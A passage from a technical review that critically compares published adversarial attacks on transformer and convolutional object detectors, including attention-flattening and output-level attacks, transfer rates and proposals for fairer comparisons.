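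Flat attention may be a symptom of damage to the tokens. If the noise makes all the tokens nearly identical, their keys also become nearly identical, apart from the position codes, and each row of attention flattens. The decoder would then fail because the tokens no longer describe the objects, and restoring the original attention weights wouldn't recover that information.

Attention maps can't settle whether corrupted attention causes the detector to fail. Nazeri and colleagues examined DETR's last encoder layer under PGD and under C&W, an attack that searches for a small perturbation that causes an error. The highlighted regions shrank under both, and most under their own output-level attack. They reasonably take this as evidence that the attacks disrupt attention, but it also means that attention changes when the detector fails, even if the attack didn't target attention.

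### What happens when attackers target other features

The missing control would be easy to build. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes an older attack called UEA, which trains a generator to push a backbone's feature map towards a fixed random one. The control could keep the attention attack's PGD and squared error but use UEA's kind of target, or shuffle the backbone's tokens instead of the logits. Jayasundara and colleagues include UEA as a baseline, and it leaves DETR with 28.5 mAP, but its noise was computed on a different model, so the result is little evidence of how a feature attack with full access to DETR would perform.

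An earlier attack gives good reason to expect this one to succeed. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) flattened a feature map in the middle of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, using only the map's standard deviation as the loss, without labels or boxes. The paper's "dispersion" is the spread of the feature values, which the attacker reduces. Both attacks flatten values, but in the attention attack "dispersion" means spreading the weights evenly.

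Lu and colleagues then tested the images on CNN detectors whose gradients they had not used. On COCO, Faster R-CNN scored 2.5 mAP and RetinaNet 5.3, while YOLOv3 scored 19.8. The noise was twice as large as in the attention attack and took 100 steps to compute, so these scores aren't comparable with those above. Still, flattening an internal representation can severely reduce the accuracy of a detector that has no attention layers.

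Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, ran a test close to the missing control, but on general-purpose vision transformers instead of detectors. They attacked either the last layer's attention weights or the model's embedding, the feature vectors it passes to later tasks. Both attacks used the same budget and 250 steps.

Attacking the embedding worked better on tasks that depend on the image as a whole. On the classifier ViT-B/16, with a budget of 2/255, the embedding attack succeeded on 97.9% of images and the attention attack on 86.4%. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the attention attack was more effective. Segmentation is scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. At a budget of 8/255, the attention attack lowered the score of the larger of two models from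 0.450 to 0.010, while the embedding attack lowered it to 0.044.

Locations matter in detection as they do in segmentation, so an attention objective may well have an advantage there. But the embedding attack alone removed 90% of the segmentation score. If detectors behave the same way, an attack on ordinary features would also bring DETR's score close to zero, and attention would be a slightly better target rather than the only weak point. Silva and colleagues used attention weights, not logits, so they may have understated the advantage of targeting attention.

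### Changing the attention on a clean image

A more direct test would be to overwrite the object tokens' attention in DETR's last encoder layer with equal weights of 1/600 on a clean image, then run the rest of the detector as usual. If mAP fell to around 1, flat attention would be enough to explain the attack, but if it stayed near 40, most of the damage would have to have another cause. The reverse test would be to put the clean attention weights back into the attacked run and measure how much mAP recovers. Jayasundara and colleagues run neither test, though both need less computation than the attack because they require no optimisation.

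The closest published experiment is in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025). The researchers randomly set parts of the query, key and value projections to zero in trained detectors and tested them on clean COCO images, with 100 random choices for each setting. They scored the boxes with a variant of overlap that also accounts for the distance between boxes that don't touch, and the classes with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

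DETR relied heavily on its encoder attention. Zeroing half of the projections in all six layers lowered the box score by 39 points from 70.35 and the F1 score by 29 points from 85.17. The metrics differ, but this looks much worse than the 3.9 points of mAP that Carion and colleagues lost by training DETR without encoder layers, which gave the model a chance to adapt. An attack on attention throughout the encoder would therefore plausibly do severe damage.

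Damaging one layer at a time had much less effect. When Hütten and colleagues zeroed 30% of the projections in a single encoder layer of DETR, the F1 score changed by about one point at most. From the fourth layer onwards, the later the damaged layer, the more the box score fell. In Deformable DETR, damaging the last encoder layer did the most harm, lowering the box score by 3.6 points. In DINO, damaging any one layer made almost no difference.

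I think this is mild evidence that flattening the last layer's attention isn't enough to cause the collapse by itself. It's only mild because zeroing a random 30% leaves most of the attention working, while the corrupted targets leave much less. The scores also exclude unmatched detections, so they may not reflect errors that would lower mAP. The experiment is even less informative for DINO, because Hütten and colleagues didn't alter the layers that predict its sampling offsets and weights, which an attack on deformable attention has to change.

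## Output-level attacks on the same detectors, and how the two kinds compare

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attention attack mainly with AFOG, the output-level attack by Yahn and colleagues. Both attacks use the same noise budget and ten PGD steps, so this is the closest published test of whether attention is the better target. The attention attack is clearly stronger on DETR, but the result on DINO depends on which version of AFOG it is compared with, and Jayasundara and colleagues left out the version that works best on DINO.

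### How AFOG works

As labels, AFOG uses the detector's own clean-image predictions with a confidence above 0.5. Its learned weighting map $A$ multiplies the noise $P$ position by position before the attacker adds it to the image $x$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[x + A \odot P\right]$$

The attack updates the noise in signed steps, as in ordinary PGD. It updates the map using the map's normalised gradient at a rate of 0.1, which worked best on the three detectors where Yahn and colleagues compared rates. Their equations add the gradients but their pseudocode subtracts them, so the sign is worth checking against the released code before reimplementing the attack.

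If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image, then, ignoring the clipping, the gradient is $A \odot g$ for the noise $P$ and $P \odot g$ for the map $A$. While the map stays positive, $A \odot g$ has the same signs as $g$, so the noise moves in the same direction as in plain PGD. The map only changes how much of the noise reaches the image. For example, where the noise raises a pixel value, the map's entry grows if raising the value helps the attack. If lowering the value would help, the entry shrinks and weakens the noise until the noise changes sign.

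Clipping limits the map's benefit. According to the pseudocode, the attacker clips the weighted noise but not $P$ itself. With steps of 2 levels, $P$ can reach 28 levels where the gradient always points the same way. Halving that still leaves 14 levels, which clipping cuts to 8. The map should therefore matter mostly where the gradient keeps changing direction. It also doesn't confine the noise to a few weak spots, since the noise on DETR-R50 changes 97% of the pixels, by 4.4 levels on average.

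Yahn and colleagues tested the attack with and without the map. The map improved the attack by 15.1% on average across twelve detectors, with the largest gain, 30.6%, on DINO with an InternImage backbone. If these percentages refer to the mAP that remains, plain PGD on classes and boxes causes nearly all of the drop. Without the map, the attack would reduce InternImage from a clean score of 56.9 to about 10.5, instead of 7.3. Assuming the average gain, it would reduce DETR-R50 to 4.8 instead of 4.1.

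### Making every object vanish

AFOG-V, the vanishing version, replaces the labels with an empty list and pushes the predictions towards it, so that the detector reports no objects. AFOG-F, the fabricating version, keeps even the low-confidence predictions as labels, sets their confidence to 1 and pushes the detector to report them all.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect than adding the map. AFOG-V left a lower mAP than AFOG on eleven of the twelve detectors, with DETR-R50 as the only exception. These are the scores for the four detectors on which Jayasundara and colleagues did not test their attack:

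| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

DETA keeps 41% of its clean score under AFOG, scoring 25.6, but only 6% under AFOG-V with the same budget and number of steps. Its apparent robustness to AFOG was mostly due to the attack having the wrong objective.

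Yahn and colleagues don't test why the labels matter so much, but redundant predictions are a plausible reason. If an attack stops one object query from detecting a dog, another may still detect it. DETA has more redundant predictions because its training assigns several to each object, and it removes the duplicates afterwards. An attack with an empty list of labels targets all the predictions at once.

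AFOG-F is the weakest of the three on both DETR models. In a sample image, it fills the scene with false boxes, but the detector still correctly detects the person in the centre. False boxes lower mAP only slightly if the detector gives them less confidence than the correct ones, because the correct boxes still rank first.

The ranking of predictions also matters for AFOG-V. Halving the confidence of every prediction would leave mAP unchanged, so lowering confidence is not enough by itself. To lower mAP, the noise has to change the order of the predictions, make the boxes less accurate, or push correct predictions below any confidence cut-off the evaluation applies.

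### Using the losses from every decoder layer

Nazeri and colleagues designed their attack for DETR and used the predictions from each of its six decoder layers. *Applied Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the numbers below come from the 2024 preprint.

The attack has two stages. The attacker first takes a single gradient step that lowers the confidence in the true classes, using the final output and the decoder layers together. Call the resulting image $x_1$. The attacker then takes 200 steps to minimise

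$$\omega_1\|x_{\text{adv}}-x_1\|^2 + \omega_2\, c\, f(x_{\text{adv}}) - \omega_3\sum_k J^k_{\text{box}} - \omega_4\sum_k J^k_{\text{IoU}}$$

The first term keeps the noise small. In the second, $f$ is the C&W attack's margin between class scores and $c$ is a constant set to 0.8. The last two terms reward wrong coordinates and poor overlap, and are summed over the final output and the decoder layers. A grid search sets the weights $\omega$. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, the attacker writes each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimises $w$.

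The penalty on the noise measures the distance from $x_1$, so it doesn't count the change made in the first stage. The attack uses the intermediate layers' class predictions only in that stage, and after it those layers contribute only their boxes. Nazeri and colleagues don't report a version without the intermediate losses, so it's unclear how much these losses help.

They tested the attack on COCO and on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with nine classes. For KITTI, they retrained each detector for 25 epochs and tested on 1,871 images. The table gives average precision out of 100, with PGD and C&W at their strongest settings.

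| Detector | COCO clean | PGD | C&W | Nazeri et al. | KITTI clean | PGD | C&W | Nazeri et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| DETR-DC5-R50 | 43.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 35.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 36.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| DETR-DC5-R101 | 44.9 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 38.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

On COCO, the new attack beats PGD by almost 3 points on the two dilated models and is slightly weaker on the other two. On KITTI, PGD is stronger on all four, leaving less than half as much average precision as the new attack. Nazeri and colleagues argue that their noise is much less visible than PGD's, which would make the weaker results a reasonable trade. But they support that with sample images and don't report the average size of the noise, so we can't tell from the table which attack does more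 damage for a given amount of change to the image.

PGD could probably have done better too. In the setting shown, each step is 0.1, or about 25 levels, but the stated bound is 10 levels, so every step moves each pixel value to one end of its allowed range. This PGD also uses only the class loss. AFOG, with finer steps and a box loss, leaves DETR-R50 with 4.1 under a tighter bound of 8 levels, compared with 7.0 for this PGD. Taking more steps matters even more than these details. A single signed step of 0.03 leaves DETR-R50 with 32.7, and ten such steps leave it with 9.5.

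### Attention maps under output-level attacks

Neither attack includes attention in its objective, yet both change it. Yahn and colleagues plotted the attention of one token, located on an elephant, in the last encoder layer of DETR-R50. At the start of the attack, the token attends to the rest of the elephant's body. By the eighth step, its attention map no longer follows the elephant's shape.

They call this "catastrophic forgetting", a term that usually means a network loses an old skill when it trains on something new. That does not happen here, because the attack leaves the detector's parameters unchanged. If the network receives the clean elephant image again, its attention will return to normal.

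AFOG most often fails on the main subject of a photograph, such as a person in the centre. Yahn and colleagues show two such failures alongside a success. In the success, the encoder's attention no longer links the marked points to the rest of the object. In both failures, the link and the detections remain. The attacker's weighting map also missed the foreground in the failures, and in one of them it seems to have missed a fire hydrant entirely.

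Jayasundara and colleagues report the same pattern with AFOG and conclude that "targeting attention is more effective". But the pattern is only a correlation, and damaged features could again be the common cause. Noise would disrupt both the hydrant's attention and its detection if it corrupted the hydrant's features, and would otherwise leave both intact.

The evidence for the pattern is also weak, because it comes from a few chosen images, which for Yahn and colleagues are all from one layer of DETR. A count over all 5,000 images would show how often a detector still finds an object whose attention map has collapsed, or misses one whose map is intact. Many such exceptions would be strong evidence that attention is not the cause. But even if there were none, a common cause could still explain the pattern.

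A stronger attack doesn't always have a larger effect on the map either. Nazeri and colleagues found that their attack left the faintest map of the three they compared on a sample image. Across the COCO images, though, PGD lowered the score more than their attack did on two of the four detectors.

### Head to head on eight detectors

Jayasundara and colleagues tested dispersion, which flattens the attention of object tokens, on eight of the twelve detectors that Yahn and colleagues had attacked. Their table sets it beside AFOG but omits AFOG-V. With that column restored, the mAP under attack is as follows:

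| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

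Dispersion lowers mAP more than AFOG does on every detector except DINO with ConvNeXt, where the two differ by less than 0.1 points. On that basis, Jayasundara and colleagues claim the best result on seven of the eight detectors. When AFOG-V is included, dispersion is best only on the two DETR models. On the six DINO models, mAP averages 2.5 under AFOG-V, 5.7 under dispersion and 7.2 under AFOG.

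The result on DETR holds for all four attention targets. Even permutation, the weakest on DETR-R50, leaves 2.58, well below AFOG's 4.1. The attention attack also beat AFOG on DETR-R50 at every budget and step count that Jayasundara and colleagues tried.

On Swin-L, two of the four attention targets beat AFOG-V and the other two do worse. Re-ranking leaves 1.44 and peak-suppression 1.59, compared with 2.4 for AFOG-V. The best attention objective beats the best published output-level objective on this detector by about 1 point. The paper's abstract implies a gap of almost 6 points because it gives 7.3 as the result of the strongest prior attack.

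Re-ranking might also beat AFOG-V on the other DINO models. On Swin-L, it leaves 30% as much mAP as dispersion does. If that ratio held elsewhere, re-ranking would leave an mAP of 1.3 with ResNet-50, 1.2 with ConvNeXt, 1.7 with InternImage, 1.3 with FocalNet and 3.5 with EVA, slightly less than AFOG-V in each case. This extrapolates from a single detector, and Jayasundara and colleagues report no re-ranking results for the other five models. But it shows that AFOG-V's lead on DINO may disappear when the attention attack uses a better target.

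### Where attention objectives are stronger

The published results support the claim that attention objectives are stronger for DETR, but do not settle it for DINO. This difference between the detectors might be due to their type of attention, since only DETR's encoder has query-key products to attack.

But the split could also come from the output-level attacks. AFOG-V leaves the two DETR models with about 11% of their clean scores, and the other ten detectors with between 2% and 7%. The DETR models have the lowest clean scores of the twelve but the highest scores under AFOG-V. Something about DETR makes this objective less effective, so part of the attention attack's lead on those models may reflect a weak comparison attack. An obvious way to try to strengthen the comparison is to add the intermediate decoder losses of Nazeri and colleagues to AFOG at the same noise budget.

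Testing the attention objectives on Deformable DETR would help separate these explanations. It has deformable attention and the same ResNet-50 backbone as one of the DETR models, but lacks most of DINO's changes to training. AFOG-V lowers its score to 1.5. If the score stayed clearly above 1.5 under the best attention objective, the type of attention would become a more likely reason for the split, although Deformable DETR and DETR also differ in their feature maps and number of object queries.

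The two kinds of objective can be combined. With visible patches, adding an attention loss to a class loss usually worked better than using either alone. Jayasundara and colleagues don't report a combination for faint noise. If adding the attention loss to AFOG-V made that attack much stronger, it would be good evidence that output-level gradients miss something in the attention layers, as the theory about the softmax predicts.

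### What the comparison tables mix together

A table in Yahn and colleagues also compares AFOG with eleven earlier attacks on DETR-R50 and Swin, and Jayasundara and colleagues reuse ten of its rows. Few of the rows in either table measure the same thing, so neither table establishes the large lead it appears to show for the newest attack.

The 21.0 mAP listed for Attention-Fool on DETR-R50 comes from the corner-patch experiment on 100 images, where the clean score was 53.0. The patch therefore cut mAP by 60%, while AFOG cut it by 90% from a clean score of 42.1. Both tables list 10 to 150 steps, although Lovisotto and colleagues used 1,000 for DETR. With a ResNet-101 backbone, the same attack left 2.07 mAP, lower than AFOG's 5.2 on that model, but the tables have no column for it.

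Many other rows are transfer attacks, made without access to the victim's gradients. Yahn and colleagues report an 82.7% improvement on Swin by comparing AFOG's 7.3 with 42.3 for an attack called GHFD. GHFD's noise comes from Faster R-CNN, a CNN detector, and has twice the budget. A white-box attack should easily beat a transfer attack, so the gap mostly reflects the advantage of having access to the victim.

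The division into "surrogate" and "victim" attacks isn't reliable either. The table lists GARSDC as surrogate-based, while the paper's text groups it with the victim-based attacks. The table lists OATB and EBAD as victim-based, but the title of the OATB paper describes a "transfer-based black-box" attack, and EBAD computes its noise on other models and uses the victim only to evaluate the loss. Without OATB and EBAD, the patch is the only earlier victim-based result for DETR-R50.

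Both tables therefore lack the most useful baseline, plain PGD on the detector's own loss with the victim's gradients and a budget of 8/255. The closest result is AFOG with its map switched off. Jayasundara and colleagues discuss the attack of Nazeri and colleagues in their text but don't list its results.

Another problem is that the numbers in the Swin column may not belong to DINO. Yahn and colleagues took most of the column's entries from the GHFD paper and headed it "Swin". Jayasundara and colleagues copied the entries under the heading "DINO". Swin is a backbone that works with several kinds of detector, and neither table gives the clean score of the model behind the copied numbers.

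The papers also name different parts of COCO. Jayasundara and colleagues use the validation set of 5,000 images. Yahn and colleagues name "test-dev" and say that it has 5,000 images, but test-dev has about 20,000 and its labels are not public. They probably used the validation set and misnamed it, since their clean score of 42.1 for DETR-R50 nearly matches the 42.0 that Carion and colleagues report on that set. The eight clean scores are identical in the two papers, which could be because both used the validation set or because the later paper copied the scores.

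This uncertainty matters less for DETR-R50, because Jayasundara and colleagues must have run AFOG themselves. They report its results at different budgets and in a transfer test, neither of which appears in the original AFOG paper. Once they had AFOG working, they would have needed to change only the labels to run AFOG-V.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of objectives should keep everything else the same. The published one changes the optimiser as well, because AFOG has a weighting map and the attention attack does not. A fair test would need to meet these conditions:

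- One team runs every attack on the same trained models and images, with the same image sizes, confidence cut-off and scoring code.
- Every attack has the same budget, starting noise, step size and number of steps, and either all of them use a weighting map or none does.
- The output-level side includes plain PGD, AFOG-V and a version with intermediate decoder losses, and the attention side includes all four targets on every detector.
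- The researchers choose each side's best objective on separate images, so that having more objectives to try gives no advantage on the test set.
- A third group of attacks targets ordinary features inside the detector, to show whether any advantage belongs to attention or to internal objectives in general.
- Each attack runs several times from different random noise, because the papers give a single score per setting and some of the gaps are small.

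Some of the runs should also use a budget smaller than 8/255. At 8/255, both kinds of attack already remove more than 90% of the mAP on most detectors. Stopping after ten steps may also favor the objective that lowers mAP fastest over the one that would eventually lower it most. A more informative comparison would find the budget at which each attack halves a detector's mAP, and would continue each run until the mAP stops falling.

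Testing re-ranking on the remaining DINO models would be a first step that needs little compute. AFOG takes between 2.7 and 9 seconds per image on the ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, InternImage and FocalNet versions, using an Nvidia A100 processor. If re-ranking takes about as long, running it on all 5,000 images for these four detectors would take around 32 hours. EVA, at 54 seconds per image, would take another 75 hours.

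## Whether the weakness is special to transformers

The claim that transformer detectors have a special weakness can mean three things: that they are easier to break than convolutional ones, that noise made for one family does little harm to the other, or that transformers fail in a way that CNNs don't. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a transformer might have its own way of failing and still be harder to break overall.

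### Convolutional detectors collapse too

Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG on three CNN detectors as well, with the same budget of 8/255. They compared it with TOG, an older output-level attack designed for CNN detectors. The table adds three of their transformer results:

| Detector | Dataset | Clean mAP | AFOG | Share kept under AFOG | TOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-300 | VOC | 76.1 | 0.50 | 0.7% | 0.86 |
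| YOLOv3 | VOC | 83.4 | 2.28 | 2.7% | 0.56 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | 67.4 | 2.38 | 3.5% | 2.64 |
| DETR-R50 | COCO | 42.1 | 4.1 | 9.7% | |
| Deformable DETR | COCO | 44.5 | 4.8 | 10.8% | |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | COCO | 49.2 | 5.3 | 10.8% | |

Yahn and colleagues took the TOG scores from the TOG paper. Their text gives slightly different AFOG scores for YOLOv3 (2.62) and Faster R-CNN (2.07). Either way, the CNN detectors keep less than 4% of their clean scores and the three transformers keep about 10%, so these results don't suggest that transformers are easier to break.

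The comparison doesn't show that transformers are more robust either, because the two groups were tested on different datasets. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, and its usual score counts a box as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. COCO has 80 classes and averages over ten overlap thresholds. If noise loosens a box until its overlap with the object is 0.62, the box still counts in full on VOC but passes only three of COCO's ten thresholds. This difference in scoring should make the transformers look more fragile, so correcting for it would probably increase their lead. But the models also differ in age, training and image size, and nobody knows how much those differences matter.

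The same attack on the same type of detector can give very different results in different studies. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reimplemented TOG and ran it on COCO with ten steps and a slightly larger budget of 10/255. Faster R-CNN fell from 58.1 to 25.8 and YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 21.7, both scored at an overlap of 0.5. Faster R-CNN kept 44% of its score, compared with 4% in the TOG paper. Transformers would look far more fragile than Faster R-CNN if AFOG's result on DETR were compared with the 44%, but slightly tougher if it were compared with the 4%.

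Nguyen and colleagues also attacked seven detectors under equal conditions, using EBAD on 500 COCO images. DETR lost the least, 8% of its score, and a YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone lost the most, 43%. The researchers suggest that transformer-based detectors may be more robust, but the 8% reflects EBAD's weakness against DETR more than DETR's robustness. Noise computed on the MobileNet YOLOv3 lowered DETR's score by 8.2%, slightly more than noise computed on DETR itself, so access to DETR's gradients gained the attacker nothing. In another of their tests, random noise of the same size lowered DETR's score by 5.5%. AFOG lowers it by 90% with a smaller budget.

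### RT-DETR, recent YOLO models and Grounding DINO

A more useful comparison is *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), in which Liang, Luo and Yuan trained a separate visible patch against each of several current detectors. All the patches have output-level objectives, lowering either the detector's confidence that a person is present or the match between an image region and the word "person". The patch sits in the middle of the person, and its side is half the shorter side of the person's box, so it covers 10% of a box of 100 by 250 pixels.

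Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch, to rule out failures caused by covering alone. They reported the percentage of these images in which the adversarial patch made the detector fail. They tested on 331 images similar to the training set and on 999 street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. In a "misplaced" failure, the detector still reports a person, but in the wrong place.

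| Detector | Main type | Failures, similar images | Of which misplaced | Failures, street scenes | Of which misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Convolutional | 78.3 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | Convolutional | 65.3 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 7.6 |
| YOLO-World | Convolutional, text-prompted | 18.2 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 2.9 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Transformer | 61.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 19.2 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | Transformer, text-prompted | 63.6 | 14.2 | 62.1 | 53.3 |
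| Grounding DINO, Base | Transformer, text-prompted | 54.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 | 38.9 |

RT-DETRv2 is a real-time descendant of DETR, and Grounding DINO extends DINO to find objects described in words. On both sets of images, the three transformers fall within the range of the YOLO models. With about 300 images, sampling error is around 5 or 6 points either way, so the gap between RT-DETRv2 and YOLO26s on the similar images is within sampling error.

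YOLO-World is the outlier. Liang and colleagues count its detections at a confidence of 0.3 or higher, compared with 0.5 for the detectors without text prompts, so a patch has to lower its confidence further. But Grounding DINO has the same 0.3 cut-off and fails about three times as often on the similar images. The family labels are also rough, since YOLO11 has a small self-attention block near the end of its backbone.

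The detectors differ more clearly in how they fail than in how often. On the street scenes, nearly all of Grounding DINO Base's failures are misplaced boxes, while YOLO-World's are mostly cases where it detects nobody. Liang and colleagues attribute the type of failure largely to a model's output format, with a smaller role for architecture. These two detectors share an output format and a cut-off, so something else must explain the difference. It could be attention, but it could also be training data or the way each model produces boxes. The experiment doesn't measure what happens inside the detectors.

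### Noise from DETR on a convolutional detector

The claim that noise stays within its family comes mostly from Nazeri and colleagues. In symbols, their transfer rate for noise computed on model $n$ and tested on model $m$ is

$$TR_{m,n} = \frac{AP^m_{\text{clean}} - AP^m_{\text{adv}(n)}}{AP^n_{\text{clean}} - AP^n_{\text{adv}(n)}}$$

A rate above 100% means that the noise costs the tested model more points than its source. These are the rates for noise computed on DETR-R50, where FGSM is an attack that takes a single signed gradient step:

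| Dataset and attack | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FGSM | 96.8% | 71.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| COCO, PGD | 109.0% | 106.2% | 109.3% | 54.8% |
| COCO, C&W | 99.1% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| COCO, Nazeri and colleagues' attack | 99.5% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 43.5% |
| KITTI, FGSM | 77.9% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 84.1% |
| KITTI, PGD | 92.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 77.6% |
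| KITTI, C&W | 88.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% |

Nazeri and colleagues describe transfer to Faster R-CNN as limited. On COCO, PGD noise transfers to it at about half the rate seen within the DETR family, and noise from their own attack, which uses DETR's decoder losses, transfers at an even lower rate. But FGSM noise transfers about as well to Faster R-CNN as to DETR-R101-DC5 on COCO, and on KITTI it transfers better to Faster R-CNN than to any of the other DETR models. Noise computed on the other three DETR models gives similar results, with transfer rates to Faster R-CNN of up to 71% on COCO and 106% on KITTI.

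The higher rates on KITTI are partly an effect of the formula, which counts points lost, so a detector with a higher clean score has more to lose. Faster R-CNN scores 55.3 on clean KITTI images, and PGD noise from DETR-R50 lowers that by about 26 points, or 47%. On COCO, the same attack lowers its score by about 18 points. The standard release of Faster R-CNN scores around 37 on clean COCO images, so this is a loss of about 48%, nearly the same share as on KITTI. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that the KITTI result might reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the difference in clean scores seems enough to explain it.

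They also propose combining different kinds of detector as a defence, but a second detector that loses half its score to noise made for the first would be a weak backup.

Adversarial noise often transfers no better between CNN detectors than between CNNs and transformers, so limited transfer does not indicate anything particular to transformers. In the seven-detector test by Nguyen and colleagues, EBAD noise computed on Faster R-CNN lowered that model's score by 17.4%. Among the other CNN detectors, it lowered RetinaNet's score by 19.1%, but FCOS's by only 6.6% and YOLOv3's by 6.0%. EBAD is too weak for these percentages to be reliable estimates for other attacks, but the pattern gives no reason to think that the difference between CNNs and transformers is the main barrier to transfer.

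### Noise from convolutional detectors on transformers

Noise made on a CNN detector can also work against a transformer detector. In Jayasundara and colleagues' comparison table, GHFD, whose noise comes from Faster R-CNN, reduces DETR-R50 to 12.7 mAP, though with twice the usual budget. Jayasundara and colleagues nevertheless say that noise transfers poorly from CNN detectors to the DETR family. They cite Nazeri and colleagues, who tested only transfer from DETR to a CNN detector.

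The broadest test is again by Nguyen and colleagues. They computed noise on four CNN detectors together: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and FCOS. They used a fifth, RetinaNet, as the victim during the attack, then tested the finished images on detectors that had played no part in it. The table shows the percentage of mAP that some of these lost, with random noise of the same size for comparison:

| Detector | Main type | Backbone | Random noise | Transferred noise |
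|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | Convolutional | ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| DETR | Transformer | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional | ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 23.3 |
| RTMDet-L | Convolutional | Its own, convolutional | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| YOLOv3 | Convolutional | MobileNet | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Grounding DINO | Transformer | Swin-T | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Transformer | Swin-B | 2.5 | 6.1 |

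DETR loses about as much as the CNN detectors with similar backbones. RTMDet, a fairly recent convolutional detector, is nearly as robust as Grounding DINO. Nguyen and colleagues read the smaller losses as a sign that newer architectures may be more robust, but the old YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone also loses less than 10%.

### The shared backbone

The losses correlate more closely with a detector's backbone than with its family. In the full set of results, among detectors that played no part in the attack, all those with a ResNet or closely related ResNeXt backbone lost between 20% and 28%, while all the others lost less than 14%. Two of the four source models had a ResNet-50 backbone, as did RetinaNet, so the noise was presumably good at disrupting ResNet features.

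A smaller study supports part of this. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) compared noise from three detectors on nine models and reports that noise from ResNet-based detectors can attack most of them, which suggests that this noise also works on models not based on ResNet.

The seven-detector test with EBAD shows no such effect on DETR, which lost an average of 7.8% to noise from the three other ResNet-50 detectors and 7.9% to noise from the three with different backbones. But DETR loses about 5.5% to random noise alone, so little damage transferred from either group, and a backbone effect would have been hard to see.

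The same question applies to the transfer result for attention attacks. Jayasundara and colleagues computed dispersion noise on DETR-R50 and tested it on DINO with a ResNet-50, then did the reverse. They repeated both tests with AFOG. The last column uses Nazeri and colleagues' formula on the scores from these tests.

| Direction | Attack | mAP on the source | mAP on the tested model | Transfer rate |
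|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | AFOG | 4.1 | 17.81 | 83% |
| DETR to DINO | Dispersion | 0.97 | 12.19 | 90% |
| DINO to DETR | AFOG | 5.3 | 13.20 | 66% |
| DINO to DETR | Dispersion | 4.18 | 12.35 | 66% |

Dispersion leaves a lower score than AFOG when attacks transfer in either direction between DETR and DINO, and the margin is clear from DETR to DINO. But from DINO to DETR, the two attacks have the same transfer rate, even though AFOG has no attention objective.

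Noise that flattens DETR's query-key logits lowers DINO's score by 75%, although DINO's encoder doesn't compute query-key logits. A vulnerability common to both forms of attention could explain this, but so could damage to the ResNet-50 features that both encoders receive. The two backbones' weights differ, but they are probably still similar because both backbones usually start from the same kind of pretraining on ImageNet and then train on COCO.

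Two further tests would help to separate these explanations. The first is to run the DETR noise on DINO with a Swin-L or ConvNeXt backbone, both of which Jayasundara and colleagues already attacked. If the damage mostly disappeared, the backbone would be the likely reason for the transfer. The second is to run the noise on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. If that model also lost 70%, the noise would clearly not depend on attention. The same question remains open for Wang and colleagues' patch, which also did the least damage to the one DINO model with a Swin backbone.

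### Internal targets in convolutional detectors

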